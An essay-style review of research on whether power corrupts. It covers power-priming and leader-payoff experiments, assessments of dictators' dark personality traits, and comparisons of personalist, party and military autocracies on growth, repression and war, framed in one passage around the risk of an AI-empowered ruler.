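Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Galinsky used priming in 2010 to study hypocrisy. They asked people how acceptable it was to take an abandoned bicycle, cheat on taxes or break the speed limit. People primed to feel powerful judged these acts more leniently when they imagined doing them themselves than when others did them. People primed to feel powerless applied roughly the same standard to both. In another experiment, powerful participants condemned cheating more than powerless ones did, but also cheated more. Participants who thought their power was illegitimate judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. If that result is right, a ruler who feels entitled to rule may be more dangerous than one who thinks their power is illegitimate.

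We should be cautious about this result because it depends on priming. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) traces the decline of the best-known priming claim, that words about old age make people walk more slowly. Large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance, failed to reproduce such effects, and priming theorists have largely abandoned the research. Writing about a memory is a less subtle method than showing people a few words, so power priming could work even if the other kind does not. But other findings about the feeling of power have also shrunk under testing:

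- Ranehill and colleagues (2015) had 200 people adopt expansive or contractive postures. The expansive "power poses" made people report feeling more powerful, but did not change their hormones or their behaviour in any of three tasks.
- *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated an experiment by Lammers and others with 295 people instead of 113. The effect on boldness did not appear, and the effects on stereotyping were much smaller than before.
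- Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019), in *When those who know do share*, found that power did not make team members keep useful information to themselves.

### Leaders dividing real money

Experiments that give people actual control over others avoid this problem. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) is the most informative. The researchers recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, with 100 points worth $5.60. The followers were in the same room but had no say. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders had three options to choose from, and others had a fourth that was much more profitable.

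| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (fourth option) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Compared with the default, the antisocial option gives the leader 50 more points and costs the followers 60 in total. The very antisocial option gives the leader 150 more and costs them 180. Both options move money to the leader and reduce the total amount the group receives.

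An estimated 39% of leaders made an antisocial choice when they had one follower and three options. This rose to 61% with three followers and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts.

However, the extra power changed the decision in other ways. With three followers, the leader's gain of 50 costs each follower 20 instead of 60, so taking it may feel less harmful. The fourth option offers a gain three times as large, which might tempt someone who would refuse the smaller one. It also makes two of the four options antisocial, rather than one of three, so even leaders who chose at random would do more harm.

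In a second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do and told them the result. Only 3% endorsed the antisocial option. Each leader started with one follower and could take 100 points and leave 70, take 90 and leave 90, or take 150 and leave 10. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders received two more followers. After another five, they also gained the option to take 250 points and leave each follower 10.

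Many leaders broke the rule they had just endorsed. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option in the poll, 47% of those who stayed at low power never acted antisocially in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

Antisocial behaviour increased most when the stakes rose. At the start, the leaders who would later gain power had an estimated 20% chance of acting antisocially in all five decisions. This rose to 25% when they got more followers, an increase that could easily be random, and then to 39% when the 250-point option appeared. Among leaders who never gained power, the figure stayed between 13% and 15%.

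Bendahan and colleagues explain this by assuming that breaking a norm causes psychological discomfort, which lessens as power grows. But the same behaviour could occur without any change in conscience. A leader might feel guilty enough about breaking the rule that it would take 100 points to make up for it. He would then refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150.

There is some evidence that power also changes how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) similarly varied how many followers and payout options leaders had, and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. This change in reasoning is closer to what Acton meant by corruption than taking a larger prize is.

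### Whether good character protects people

Seven weeks before the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues gave participants a personality test that included a measure of honesty. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but when they gained power, their antisocial choices increased about as much as everyone else's. So an honest leader with a lot of power might still behave better than a dishonest one, but worse than they did with less power. The experiment had only 168 leaders, so it could have missed a modest protective effect of honesty.

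The researchers also measured testosterone in saliva. Gaining power increased antisocial choices in leaders with both high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. The analysis accounted for sex, which matters because the men's levels were on average more than five times the women's. The researchers did not alter the leaders' testosterone, so it could be a marker for some other trait. Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that power would increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, reports that their study linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

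Other researchers have found that character matters more. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. MacLellan describes a similar 2001 result by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, who had students divide work between themselves and absent partners. Students who saw relationships as exchanges gave their partners more of the work, while those who felt responsible for other people took more of it themselves.

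Even a passing thought might reverse power's effect on behaviour. In two experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers first had people think of good or bad things about cheating. Power then increased cheating among those who had thought of good things and reduced it among those who had thought of bad things. Perhaps power makes people more confident in whatever they already think.

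These results conflict with Bendahan and colleagues' finding about honesty, perhaps because the temptations differed. Leaders in Bendahan's game gained new ways to make money as they gained power, whereas someone who only feels more powerful has no extra reason to be selfish. Testing people with strong moral identities in that game would be useful, since a ruler both feels powerful and has more ways to make money.

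### Power and generosity

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 works, with 14,871 participants, and found that a sense of power had no significant overall effect on helping. This counts against the idea that power simply makes people selfish, which would predict less helping. Neither the type of help nor the way researchers created the sense of power made a clear difference.

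Power's effect on helping depended on whether other people could see the help. Power increased visible help by 0.75 standard deviations, but the estimate for hidden help was a reduction of 0.37, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.02. Power also increased helping when an appeal stressed the benefits to the helper, but not when it stressed the benefits to others. These results suggest that powerful people are often generous because it benefits them, in which case a ruler with no use for a good reputation might be much less generous.

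The estimate for hidden help is less certain than it looks. In Zhu and colleagues' table, five of the 13 results behind it fall outside their own confidence intervals, apparently because someone mixed up plus and minus signs. If the intervals are right and those five results are wrong, power may have little or no effect on hidden help.

In some experiments, power made people more responsible. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues, in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, gave 824 people roles with either high power or high status, meaning the respect of others. Those with power were more willing to help or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. This is evidence against the idea that powerful people help only for show, although the study compared them with people of high status, not people without power. MacLellan mentions an experiment in which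 students playing professors remembered more about an email exchange than those playing students, perhaps because the "professors" felt responsible for it.

Respect may make power safer. A meta-analysis of 132 samples found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while those with more status behaved more ethically. Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Galinsky argue that low status is unpleasant and that power frees people to act on how they feel. Their experiment with students, described by Medical Xpress (2011), suggested that some authority and little respect could be a harmful combination. This fits a minor official better than an emperor, but a ruler may also know that his subjects obey him and despise him.

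### Separating the four explanations

Experiments are the best way to separate the effects of power from those of selection, because they assign power by chance. Ordinary students in Bendahan's game did more harm when they had more power, so bad behaviour by the powerful can't all be due to bad people seeking power. But this doesn't show how large the selection effect is in politics, where people fight to get power and the losers never rule.

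Corruption and incentives are harder to separate. In theory, priming separates them well, because remembering power changes how people feel without changing their payoffs, but it has the poorest replication record of these methods. Bendahan's game measures behaviour more reliably, but leaders with more power also faced different payoffs. A better test would vary only the number of followers each leader controlled, keeping the leader's gain and each follower's loss the same.

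To tell whether power corrupts people or discloses what they were already like, researchers need to know what they were like beforehand. The work on moral identity supports disclosure, because power brought out good behaviour in some people and bad behaviour in others. The result for honesty suggests corruption, because the change affected honest and dishonest people alike. Researchers could also take the power away. If leaders then went back to their old behaviour, power had only permitted or rewarded the bad behaviour, but if they stayed selfish, it had changed them. Bendahan and colleagues only added power, so their experiment can't show which of these happened.

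### From a student game to a country

Leaders in the first of Bendahan's experiments held power for about 15 minutes and earned between $12 and $21. They could take a few dollars from a classmate but could not jail him, and nobody spent years flattering them or hiding bad news from them. If people become corrupt only after being obeyed for a decade, an experiment this short will not detect it.

The researchers had also granted the leaders their power and could end it whenever they liked. Leaders were anonymous to their followers, but they knew that someone was recording their choices. This probably restrained some of them, so a person nobody could observe or punish might behave worse. But a student who takes $3 from a stranger when the rules allow it may be treating it as a game, so we can't infer that he would let people starve for a proportionate reward.

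In one way, though, these leaders were closer to an AI-empowered ruler than Stalin was, because their followers could not refuse, retaliate or remove them. So fear of being overthrown can't explain what they did. About four in five of the leaders with the most power still took extra money at the others' expense. The rest did not, and only conscience or the thought of the researchers held them back.

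## The personalities of people who take power

In those experiments, researchers assigned power at random. Most dictators had to fight for it, and the people who win such fights may differ from everyone else before they take power. If so, some of the harm we usually blame on the effects of power comes from the kind of people who gain it. Psychologists have looked for such differences by assessing rulers' personalities, almost always without meeting them.

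### Measuring character from a distance

Much of this research concerns four "dark" traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive people for personal gain, with little concern for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration.
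- Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Everybody has these traits to some degree, and people who score high on one tend to score high on the others.

Psychologists usually measure personality by asking people about themselves, which doesn't work with dictators. Some researchers instead use biographical material. Jerrold Post profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, and *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* credits assessments of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat with helping Jimmy Carter broker the Camp David accords. *The Personality Profile of North Korea's Kim Jong-Il* (Immelman, 2003) collected media reports about Kim and scored them on a standard inventory. Others ask people who knew the ruler, or scholars who have studied him, to fill in a questionnaire about him.

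According to *Reimagining malevolence*, many tests of psychopathy treat impulsiveness as a key feature, although psychopaths who can control their impulses may do more harm in the long run. Such tests could easily miss a psychopath who schemed for twenty years before taking over a country.

### Three dictators

Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007), in *Understanding Madmen*, asked 19 Hitler scholars to complete a 225-item questionnaire about him. Five did, and one who declined said he was guessing too much. The average person scores 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. Hitler's average scores were 78 for both paranoid and antisocial personality disorder, 77 for narcissistic and 76 for sadistic. The raters agreed only moderately on the personality disorders, with a median correlation of 0.55. Their scores for schizoid traits, meaning emotional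 detachment, ranged from 54 to 85.

Coolidge and Segal also assessed Saddam Hussein, relying on 11 Iraqis who had known him for a median of 24 years. In *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009), they added Kim, relying on one South Korean psychiatrist. Of the 14 personality disorders scored, the same six were highest for Hitler, Hussein and Kim: sadistic, paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic, schizoid and schizotypal, which involves odd beliefs and unease around other people.

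This match may partly reflect the raters' shared preconceptions about dictators. The comparison also included no democratic leaders, so we can't tell how much of the profile is unique to dictators.

The people who serve tyrants do not seem to share a personality profile. Coolidge and colleagues describe research on 21 Nuremberg defendants, whom psychologists could test in person. Inkblot tests, a crude instrument, showed no single pathological type, and the only striking similarity among the defendants was high intelligence.

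### Elected strongmen

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, did have a comparison group. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019, with about six raters for each candidate. Nai and Toros then picked out 14 leaders whom observers often call autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump, and compared them with the other 143. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were:

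| Trait | 14 "autocrats" | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

Nai and Toros give the gap in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, the same test result implies a gap of about 1.2, which is very large.

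The gap in psychopathy shrinks by almost half when these leaders are compared with other right-wing candidates. This matters because the experts leaned slightly to the left and may have judged the right more harshly. They also answered only two questions about each trait. Nai and Toros did not ask them who was an autocrat, but the experts knew these leaders' reputations. Anyone who had read about Duterte's extrajudicial killings would probably rate him as callous.

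None of the 14 was a woman. Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern, by contrast, scored somewhat lower on the dark traits, and Nai told ASCoR (2020), his research school in Amsterdam, that he was not sure why.

These leaders also faced substantial constraints. Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia resigned after six days in a new office because of protests, and Nikola Gruevski of Macedonia fled his country to escape justice. The results are therefore better evidence about the personalities of leaders who challenge democratic limits than about those of leaders who rule without any.

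### Raters who know the outcome

Coolidge's team wanted to assess Hitler's character before dictatorship or possible drug use could have changed it, so they told the historians to describe him only between the ages of 18 and 43, before he became chancellor. They later conceded that separating the earlier Hitler from the later one was probably impossible. For example, Hitler was socially awkward and preferred to talk at people rather than with them. A historian who knows about the Holocaust may see this as a symptom, even though it would be a quirk in an obscure painter.

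Some of the evidence may reflect a ruler's position rather than his personality. Coolidge and Segal suggest that Kim's title "Dear Father" borders on the delusional, but a personality cult is also useful to a regime. A ruler whose generals really are plotting against him will seem paranoid even if he used to be trusting.

A checklist that John Mayer proposed in 1993 for identifying dangerous leaders is an extreme case of this problem, because its criteria include murdering rivals, censoring the press and running a secret police. Mayer found that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of the criteria than Churchill, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush, but criteria like these made that result almost inevitable.

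People who dealt with tyrants often misjudged them. Althaus and Baumann recount that Churchill pitied Neville Chamberlain for having trusted Hitler, but thought his own trust in Stalin was justified. Tyrants may be good at hiding their character, or the signs may only be obvious afterwards.

A better study would use letters, school reports and colleagues' diaries from before each ruler took power, with the names removed. It would also compare the rulers with the rivals they beat. If the rulers were more ruthless, that would suggest ruthlessness helped them win.

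### Malevolence and fanaticism

Althaus and Baumann argue that people with very high levels of dark traits, whom they call malevolent, are probably overrepresented among political leaders and have caused some of the worst disasters in history. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power, so they are more likely to seek it. Their traits may also help them get it, since people who are reluctant to murder or betray others are at a disadvantage where the rule of law has collapsed. Dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, so leaders who had them while seeking power will probably still have them in office.

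Even a small advantage can matter a lot in a contest with many rounds. Suppose that one person in 100 would have an old friend killed to get ahead, and that such people are twice as likely as anyone else to survive each round. They would make up about 24% of the survivors after five rounds and 91% after ten.

Althaus and Baumann's main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They acknowledge that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. They name some autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent, such as Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Their comparison of Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev is more useful, because all three broadly shared an ideology but the later two did much less harm. The Soviet Union had also changed by then, though, so personality may not account for the whole difference.

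A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, makes the case less dependent on selection. It argues that powerful people are probably more malevolent than average, but that there would be a real risk even if they were not.

Althaus and colleagues give more attention to beliefs in a later paper, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a belief that humanity is divided into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They consider it a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and list leaders' personalities among several other causes. They write that malignant narcissists often led fanatical movements, while the followers were often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

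They also surveyed 1,084 people about punishment. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. Survey answers like these have no consequences, and most of these people might never act on them. But if even some of them meant it, keeping psychopaths out of power would not be enough to keep out people who want to inflict extreme suffering.

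Malevolence and fanaticism are hard to separate in practice. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that malevolent people often lead fanatical movements, and that some people's psychological traits may attract them to fanatical ideas.

### Purges as protection against coups

Some of Althaus and Baumann's readers objected that a purge of the elite is weak evidence about a ruler's character. Many dictators practise "coup-proofing", which means keeping any small group from gaining the means to seize power. They rotate or purge officers and build up rival forces alongside the army, as Hitler did with the SS. When Stalin had Marshal Tukhachevsky shot in 1937, he may have done what many people in his position would have done.

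This objection is strongest in countries where coups are common. The first ruler may refuse to kill officers he suspects and be killed as a result. His successors will learn from his death. By the fourth or fifth ruler, either someone who was always willing to kill has won the contest, or a more ordinary person has decided that he would rather kill than be killed. Saddam became president in 1979, after two decades in which coups had repeatedly decided who ruled Iraq.

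But some rulers respond to danger without killing anyone. Some move officers between commands, which makes a coup harder, and others step down when they lose their allies' support. We seldom hear about the leaders who step down.

Coup-proofing also fails to explain violence against people who could never have staged a coup, such as peasants, and it doesn't easily explain cruelty that adds nothing to a ruler's safety. Shooting a rival may protect a ruler, but Althaus and Baumann report that Stalin ordered loved ones to watch the victims being tortured. This is better evidence of sadism than the purge itself, unless it was meant as a warning to others.

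### Routes to power

Routes to power differ in how competitive they are and in what kind of person they reward. Coolidge and Segal studied three dictators, which is too few to compare routes, so the case for these differences rests mostly on reasoning.

Revolutionaries may spend years in an illegal movement, risking prison or death for a cause that will probably fail. People who mainly want money or comfort can usually find an easier way to get them. Revolution is therefore likely to favour strong belief as well as ruthlessness, which may partly explain why some revolutionary leaders kill so many people.

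A coup requires secrecy, nerve and a willingness to betray a superior, but the decisive act may take only one night. Before that, most plotters have spent their careers in an army that also promotes people for obedience and competence. Some join the plot only because they fear the ruler will purge them. The plotters' struggle with each other afterwards may select for ruthlessness more strongly than the coup itself.

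Party officials have to please their superiors for decades without alarming their colleagues. This should weed out impulsive people and favour those who are good at hiding what they want. This selection process does not reliably produce tyrants, since the same Soviet party promoted both Stalin and Gorbachev. Officials who have lived through a reign of terror also have good reason to choose a milder successor.

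The evidence about elections is more direct. In a 2019 article on 122 candidates in 55 national elections, Nai found that candidates whom experts rated higher in psychopathy tended to do better. So did those rated more conscientious or more open to new experience, so voters were not simply rewarding callousness. Elected leaders who then remove the limits on their office have been selected a second time, because many winners never try to. The high scores of Nai and Toros's 14 strongmen are consistent with this second selection favouring dark traits, though the experts' hindsight could produce the same pattern.

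An eldest son who inherits a throne under a fixed rule has not had to win any contest, so such heirs come closest to being rulers who were not selected for ambition. They are still not a random sample. People defer to them from childhood, and they may descend from someone who took the throne by force. Althaus and Baumann attribute roughly 30–50% of the variation in adult personality to genes, so some of the founder's ruthlessness could pass to his descendants. Heirs are also selected if a king chooses among his sons or if the sons fight one another for the throne.

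Kim Jong-il does not fit the selection theory well. He inherited power from his father in 1994, yet his personality ratings closely resemble those of Hitler, who rose from obscurity. If Kim's ratings are accurate, heredity, upbringing or power itself can produce such a personality without an open contest. But the ratings come from one psychiatrist, who may have been describing a typical dictator more than Kim himself. Hereditary kings offer a better test, because there are many more of them and we can judge them by what they did. If they treated their subjects as badly as usurpers did under similar conditions, selection could not be the main reason that unconstrained rulers behave badly.

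## Personalist dictatorships compared with party and military regimes

Researchers can judge a dictator's behavior by estimating his country's economic growth, recording how his police treat prisoners and counting the conflicts he starts. If rulers behave worse when nobody can check them, personalist regimes should do worse on these measures than autocracies in which a party or an officer corps limits the leader.

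### Scoring personal power

Geddes and colleagues give each regime a single label for as long as it lasts, with mixed labels such as "party-personal" for regimes that fit more than one type. This method is simple, but it doesn't show how much one man's power can change within a regime. The same party ruled the Soviet Union when Stalin had other leaders shot and when Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964.

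Newer indices therefore score personal power year by year. One of the best known comes from *How Dictatorships Work*, a 2018 book by the same three political scientists. It combines the answers to eight questions about the ruler:

- Does he personally control the security services?
- Does he promote officers for their loyalty to him, or because they come from his own ethnic group, region or party?
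- Has he created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself?
- Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial?
- Do people need his personal favour to reach high office?
- Did he found a new party to support him after taking power?
- Does he choose the members of the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee missing, or does it approve whatever he wants?

According to *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), scores of this kind measure something different from how autocratic a country is. China after Mao was thoroughly autocratic, but its leaders had to deal with a strong party. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez held highly concentrated power even though opposition parties could contest elections.

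*An index of personal power* sorts the other ways of measuring personal power into three families: scores of the constraints on a ruler, measures of how far one person dominates a regime (such as time in office), and overall judgements by experts. These measures often disagree. Blattman and colleagues compared six and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By comparison, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy had correlations between 0.73 and 0.92. All six measures of personalism broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but they disagree about Mao's China, and about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Two studies of "personalist regimes" may therefore cover quite different sets of countries.

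### How personalist rulers govern

A ruler needs armed men to protect him, but they can also kill him. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy mobilized troops to support the king of Jordan. The troops instead marched on Baghdad, overthrew the monarchy, and executed the royal family.

Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, describe a kind of coup-proofing in which rulers set rival forces against each other and also give command posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen and others who would lose a great deal if the ruler fell.

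Saddam Hussein did both after the 1991 Gulf War, when he faced Shia and Kurdish uprisings and the United States publicly called for a coup. He created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son, Qusay, and filled it with Sunnis from loyal tribes and relatives from Tikrit. These men had good reason to expect to suffer under any other government. Mainly Sunni forces defended him through repeated uprisings in the 1990s, and he fell only when the United States invaded in 2003.

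Civilian officials can also become dangerous to a ruler if they stay in one post long enough to build a following. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, kept moving them in and out of favour, which showed them that their careers, and perhaps their lives, depended on him. His foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, was sentenced to death for treason in 1977, left prison about a year later, and became prime minister in 1980.

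When no committee can refuse a ruler, his personal decisions become policy. He may also hear less bad news and have less competent subordinates, as models of loyalty and competence predict. Such subordinates are a serious handicap against a foreign army, but Chin and colleagues point out that shooting unarmed protesters takes loyalty more than skill. A mercenary who served under one of Qaddafi's sons in 2011 recalled that his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd, and the rest would run away.

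### Economic growth

Blattman and colleagues looked for a "personalist penalty" in data on up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. In one version of their data, average annual growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. At those rates, an economy would roughly triple in fifty years under an institutionalized autocracy and roughly double under a personalist one.

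These averages may reflect differences between countries rather than between kinds of government. Blattman and colleagues therefore compare each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of lasting features such as geography and colonial history. They also adjust for worldwide changes from year to year and for the country's income in each of the previous four years.

The model includes income from four earlier years because regimes often change during a slump. Suppose an economy shrinks for three years, a colonel uses the discontent to seize power, and the economy shrinks again in his first year. In a simple comparison, he would appear to have caused a decline that began before he took over. Including the earlier incomes lets us check whether his country did worse than expected after such a slump. Using eight earlier years instead of four gives broadly similar results.

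Blattman and colleagues first compared all autocracies with democracies, using eight ways of deciding which countries were autocracies. On five of the eight, becoming an autocracy went with a statistically significant fall in income of between 0.5% and 0.8% in the first year. On the other three there was little or no difference. They then used the six measures of personalism to divide the autocracies, and estimated how far income in personalist regimes fell short of income in institutionalized ones in the first year:

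| Measure of personalism | Personalist regimes compared with institutionalized autocracies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation: posts the ruler holds, freedom from party and army | −0.99% or −1.10%, depending on how autocracy is defined | Yes |
| Veto players: branches of government that can block a policy | −0.86% | Yes |
| Single label for each regime | −0.64% | No |
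| Yearly index from eight questions | +0.12% | No |
| Executive constraints: a score of 1 on the 1-to-7 scale | +0.06% | No |
| Presidentialism: weak legal checks on the executive | +0.23% | No |

So the penalty appears clearly on only two of the six measures. Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy slows growth should also believe that the damage is concentrated in personalist regimes. Whenever personalist regimes did significantly worse than institutionalized autocracies, they also did significantly worse than democracies. Institutionalized autocracies never differed significantly from democracies.

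That last result doesn't prove that parties and juntas manage economies as well as elected governments do. In the first comparison using power consolidation, the estimated gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about −0.65% to +0.71%. That range is consistent with a real penalty of 0.6%, about the size of the penalty for autocracies as a whole.

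Personalist rule is not linked to slower growth when measured by the eight-question index, which gives more weight to personal control of armed force than the power-consolidation measure does. This may be because weak parties and legislatures harm growth more than a ruler's control of armed force does.

Blattman and colleagues tried many other versions of the test. Leaving out extreme booms and slumps, or any single country, made little difference. They found no consistent evidence that personalist governments understate their GDP, which could have created a false penalty. But with most other sources of GDP data, the penalty based on single regime labels became larger and statistically significant. Personalist regimes as measured by presidentialism, however, looked better than before, and in three cases they did significantly better than institutionalized autocracies.

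Blattman and colleagues also examined where the losses might come from. When they measured personalism by power consolidation, personalist regimes had less private investment than institutionalized autocracies but similar public investment. Their chance of a riot in a given year was also nine percentage points higher, compared with an average of 25% across all countries. When the measure was veto players, personalist regimes had fewer children in school, higher child mortality, lower tax revenue relative to GDP and more civil war. On both measures, personalist regimes got less output from the same labour and capital. Neither measure was reliably linked to inflation crises, trade or market reforms.

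Low private investment fits Olson's argument that owners invest less when they fear the ruler might seize their property. Poor schooling and high child mortality fit selectorate theory, in which a ruler with few essential supporters has little reason to provide public goods. But each result depends on a different measure, so we can't use them to judge which theory explains more of the damage.

The average penalty is also a poor guide to how any one ruler will perform. The political scientist Joan Timoneda (2024) finds that many highly personalist regimes perform well. This is compatible with a lower average, because growth rates vary much more among autocracies of both kinds than among democracies. With an average gap of about one percentage point, many personalist regimes can still grow quickly and many party regimes can stagnate.

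*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) divides countries differently and reaches a different conclusion. Using data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, it finds that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have GDP per person about 20% lower. Blattman and colleagues tested a similar distinction in their data and found that personalism mattered but being a hybrid did not. Some hybrids, such as Erdogan's Turkey, are also highly personalist, so the two findings could partly reflect the same countries.

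### Torture, prisons and civil liberties

Governments can repress people by restricting civil liberties, such as the freedom to speak, meet, worship and travel, or by attacking them physically, through imprisonment, torture, disappearances and murder. Personalist rule seems to be linked more closely to physical attacks than to restrictions.

Christian Davenport compared 137 countries between 1976 and 1996 and concluded that single-party regimes were the least repressive autocracies. He argued that a mass party lets a government influence people without force, while a personalist ruler has fewer ties to the population and so fewer alternatives to violence.

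Møller and Skaaning (2013), in *Single-Party Autocracies, Ideology, and Repression*, were sceptical of Davenport's claim. A party with members in every village can watch people there as well as win them over. Party regimes also tend to have an official ideology, which can make ordinary nonconformity an offence. To test the claim, they extended the period to 2007, compared autocracies only with one another, and scored four civil liberties separately. They adjusted for modernization, population, oil income, the Muslim share of the population and the previous year's level of repression.

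Personalist and party regimes were almost the same on civil liberties. Personalist and military regimes were worse than party regimes on physical attacks, and monarchies were better. Before any adjustment, however, party regimes scored only marginally better than personalist ones, so party rule does not guarantee decent treatment. Communist regimes were worse than other autocracies on all four liberties but no worse on physical attacks. Most of them were decades old by 1976, so the data miss the worst years of Stalin and Mao.

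*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses graded scores instead of fixed labels and finds that repression increases as a dictator gathers power. This is more direct evidence on the effect of removing constraints, because it covers changes in a ruler's power as well as differences between regime types.

Low levels of violence can also be a sign of fear. If nobody dares to protest, the police have no crowds to shoot at, and a count of shootings will make the government look mild. Møller and Skaaning suggest that long-lived regimes may need less violence today because they used so much in the past. Turkmenistan under Saparmurat Niyazov, who took power in the Soviet period and ruled until his death in 2006, may be an example. He purged officials and gave important posts to his own clan, and in July 1995 his forces broke up a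 protest of a few hundred people before it could spread.

Chin and colleagues argue that personalized security forces have this deterrent effect and are also more violent when large protests do occur. Major nonviolent uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of years under autocratic rule. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko had packed the security forces with loyalists, including his eldest son. When about 20,000 people protested in March 2006, those forces crushed the movement within days.

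Military regimes show that restraining a leader doesn't always protect the public. Alemán (2021), in *The Grim Reaper*, studied 121 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that military dictatorships were especially likely to use torture and extrajudicial killing, while communist ones relied more on limiting speech, travel and association. Argentina's officers planned their "dirty war" before they took power in March 1976. Over the next seven years they killed or "disappeared" between 20,000 and 30,000 people, which was illegal under Argentine law at the time. The junta could remove its own president, as it did Viola in 1981, but the officers who held this power were part of the same campaign, so it didn't protect the people they were torturing.

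### Starting wars

The same problem appears in foreign policy. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether insiders could hold the leader to account and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. She then compared how often each kind of regime started military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars.

Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent than democracies, while military juntas and personalist regimes started more conflicts. Weeks argues that civilian officials tend to be sceptical of using force and can punish a leader who uses it foolishly. Military officers are more likely to see force as a good solution. In a personalist regime, nobody can reliably stop or remove an aggressive leader.

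Two wars illustrate the difference. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 under its president, Leopoldo Galtieri. His fellow officers didn't prevent the attack, but they removed him within days of the Argentine surrender. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, suffered a crushing defeat, and stayed in power for another 12 years.

Weeks also proposes a selection effect, in which the people who win personal power tend to have traits that make them more willing to use force. If she is right, the extra conflicts come partly from the lack of restraint and partly from the leaders' own traits. Adding a strong party committee would then reduce conflict even under the same leader, and a gentler leader might start fewer wars even without a committee.

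### How personalist rulers lose power

Personalist rulers face a high risk of exile, prison or death after losing office, which gives them a reason to hold on, and concentrating power sometimes helps them do it. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), a chapter of the book that introduced the eight-question index, finds that personalization makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the lives of party-led ones. A likely reason is that juntas often fall when officers turn against their leader, so a general who has weakened his fellow officers is safer. A party can replace its leader and survive, but it loses this advantage when the ruler weakens it.

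The death of a dictator who has gathered great power is especially likely to cause a crisis, but it doesn't always. When Niyazov died, Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov took over, promoted his own personality cult and continued to favour the same clan.

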